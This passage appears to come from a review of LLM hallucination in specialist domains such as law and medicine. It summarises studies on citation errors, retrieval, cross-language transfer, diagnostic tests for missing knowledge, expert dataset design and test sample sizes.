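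Legal answers can be wrong even when every source they cite is real. In US federal courts, the time limit for appealing a civil judgment is normally 30 days, but it is 60 when the federal government is a party. A model that accurately quotes the 30-day rule to someone suing the government would give them the wrong deadline. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether a source supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, court, date and stage of the case. It is a position paper and does not measure how models perform against this standard.

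The best-known early figures come from a 2024 study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, which asked models to answer questions about US federal court cases from memory. It reported hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that models have improved greatly since then, but that prominent law firms were still submitting hallucinated material to courts in April 2026. It also warns that people without lawyers often start from a mistaken idea of the law, which the model may accept. The paper presents this as a likely risk and doesn't measure it, but Omar and colleagues exposed the same weakness with invented diseases.

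Companies that sell legal research tools try to keep models from relying on memory by retrieving cases and statutes. According to the position paper, a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that retrieval reduces incorrect and poorly supported answers in leading tools but doesn't eliminate them. The right source is hard to find when the answer depends on exceptions, which rule outranks another, or how later courts have treated a decision. An instruction to answer only from the retrieved sources can't correct a search that returned an overruled case, just as it couldn't correct the false passages in GRAB-RAG.

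In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), models wrote essays in Japanese, and an annotator checked every law and precedent they mentioned. The models invented or misquoted about 67% of the precedents, compared with about 15% of the laws. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts, since articles of a legal code probably recur throughout legal writing, while many individual judgments appear only rarely. The models cited sources least often in criminal procedure and got 41.4% of those citations wrong. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, hallucinated more often than the other models.

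Every model hallucinated less often when the prompt included articles of law along with worked examples than when it included examples alone or no examples. This may be because the models could copy an article from the prompt instead of recalling it.

### Do gains transfer?

Some gains transfer well to specialist fields. Instruction tuning on general tasks improved PaLM's medical scores at every model size, and withholding inconsistent answers worked on medical exams as it had on general questions. Singhal and colleagues also tried worked examples of reasoning from outside medicine, and concluded that such examples mainly prepare a model for a type of problem and don't add knowledge. That would explain why they can be useful in more than one field. Offering "unknown" as a value helped on both customer-support forms and clinical notes.

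These methods all affect how a model uses the information it has, so they don't depend much on the subject. Gains that rely on particular content or a particular type of question transfer less well. Voting helped on medical exams but hurt on PubMedQA, and a rewritten prompt that improved a company's support answers didn't help on HotpotQA. We also can't expect one warning sentence to work equally well everywhere, since even within medicine its effect on invented details varied widely between models.

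There is much less evidence about languages other than English. Singhal and colleagues used only English datasets, and 87% of the studies in the review of medical summaries processed only English text. The Japanese results show that a better prompt can help in another language, but the same exam wasn't given in English, so we can't tell whether the gain is smaller than it would be in English. Claude Mythos Preview's low score on ECLeKTic suggests that knowledge itself may not carry over from one language to another. A developer can check by asking the same questions in both languages. If the model is right only in English, translating the question into English first may help more than a new instruction.

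### Missing knowledge or a poor prompt?

When a system fails in a new field, the developer has to find out whether the model lacks the facts or fails to use them. Four short tests on the questions the system got wrong distinguish between the main possible causes.

| Test | Result | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the key fact alone, in several wordings | Never right | Missing knowledge | Supply documents, or abstain |
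| Ask for the key fact alone, in several wordings | Usually right | The prompt or tuning | Revise the prompt or the training answers |
| Add a passage with the correct answer | Still wrong | Reading, reasoning or instructions | Try worked examples or a stronger model |
| Remove a detail that the answer needs | Still answers | No habit of abstaining | Name a reply for missing information |
| Ask whether an invented test or disease exists | Says no, but accepts it in a full case | Trust in the user's text | Add a warning, or check names separately |

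The published results already allow some of these diagnoses. A warning cut GPT-4o's error rate from 53% to 23%. Since the warning contained no medical facts, the improvement came from a change in how the model treated the case. The Med-PaLM results support the same conclusion. Med-PaLM was built from Flan-PaLM with the weights frozen, using 40 training answers to other questions, yet the share of answers with correct recall rose from 76% to 95%. Flan-PaLM must therefore have contained most of that knowledge already.

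Models probably don't know Japanese precedents, so training on expert answers could even do harm. Specialists write about the facts that a base model is least likely to know, so the developer has to either remove claims the model can't recall, as Becker and colleagues did, or leave the weights frozen.

### What an expert dataset needs

A dataset for a specialist field must record each answer and the conditions under which it holds. The table shows what this involves and who is qualified to check it.

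| Type of work | What each item should record | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions from the public | The patient details the answer depends on, the guideline and its date, and the harm an error could do | Clinicians who practise in that specialty and country |
| Clinical notes | The part of the transcript behind each statement, and facts the note mustn't omit | Two doctors, with a senior colleague to settle disagreements |
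| Legal questions | Jurisdiction, date, court, stage of the case, and whether the source is still valid | A lawyer qualified in that jurisdiction |
| Work in another language | The source in its original language and the local terms | A specialist who works in that language |

As with any test set, the questions should come from real use and include some with no answer. The people who write the answers shouldn't also mark the model's replies. Automatic scores can't replace human markers. Deschepper notes in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* that these scores often fail to capture clinical relevance and safety.

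Careful test design can save some of the experts' time. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, wrote 100 questions about orthodontics and had three outside orthodontists validate them. Forty-five of the questions name something that doesn't exist, so any substantive elaboration on it is unsupported. They checked citations against two publication databases. They also graded errors by severity, because a clinician might act on an invented treatment protocol, while an invented reference is less likely to harm a patient.

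Testing takes far more expert work than writing training examples. Med-PaLM needed only 40 answers for tuning, but a small test can't establish that serious errors are rare. If a system makes no major errors in $n$ randomly chosen cases, the true share of cases with one could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence. The best JSON prompt tested by Asgari and colleagues produced no major omissions in 25 notes. Even if those had been fresh notes, up to 11% of future notes could contain one. Bringing the limit below 1% would take 299 notes without a single major omission, and with two doctors checking each note, that is 598 reviews for one version of one prompt.
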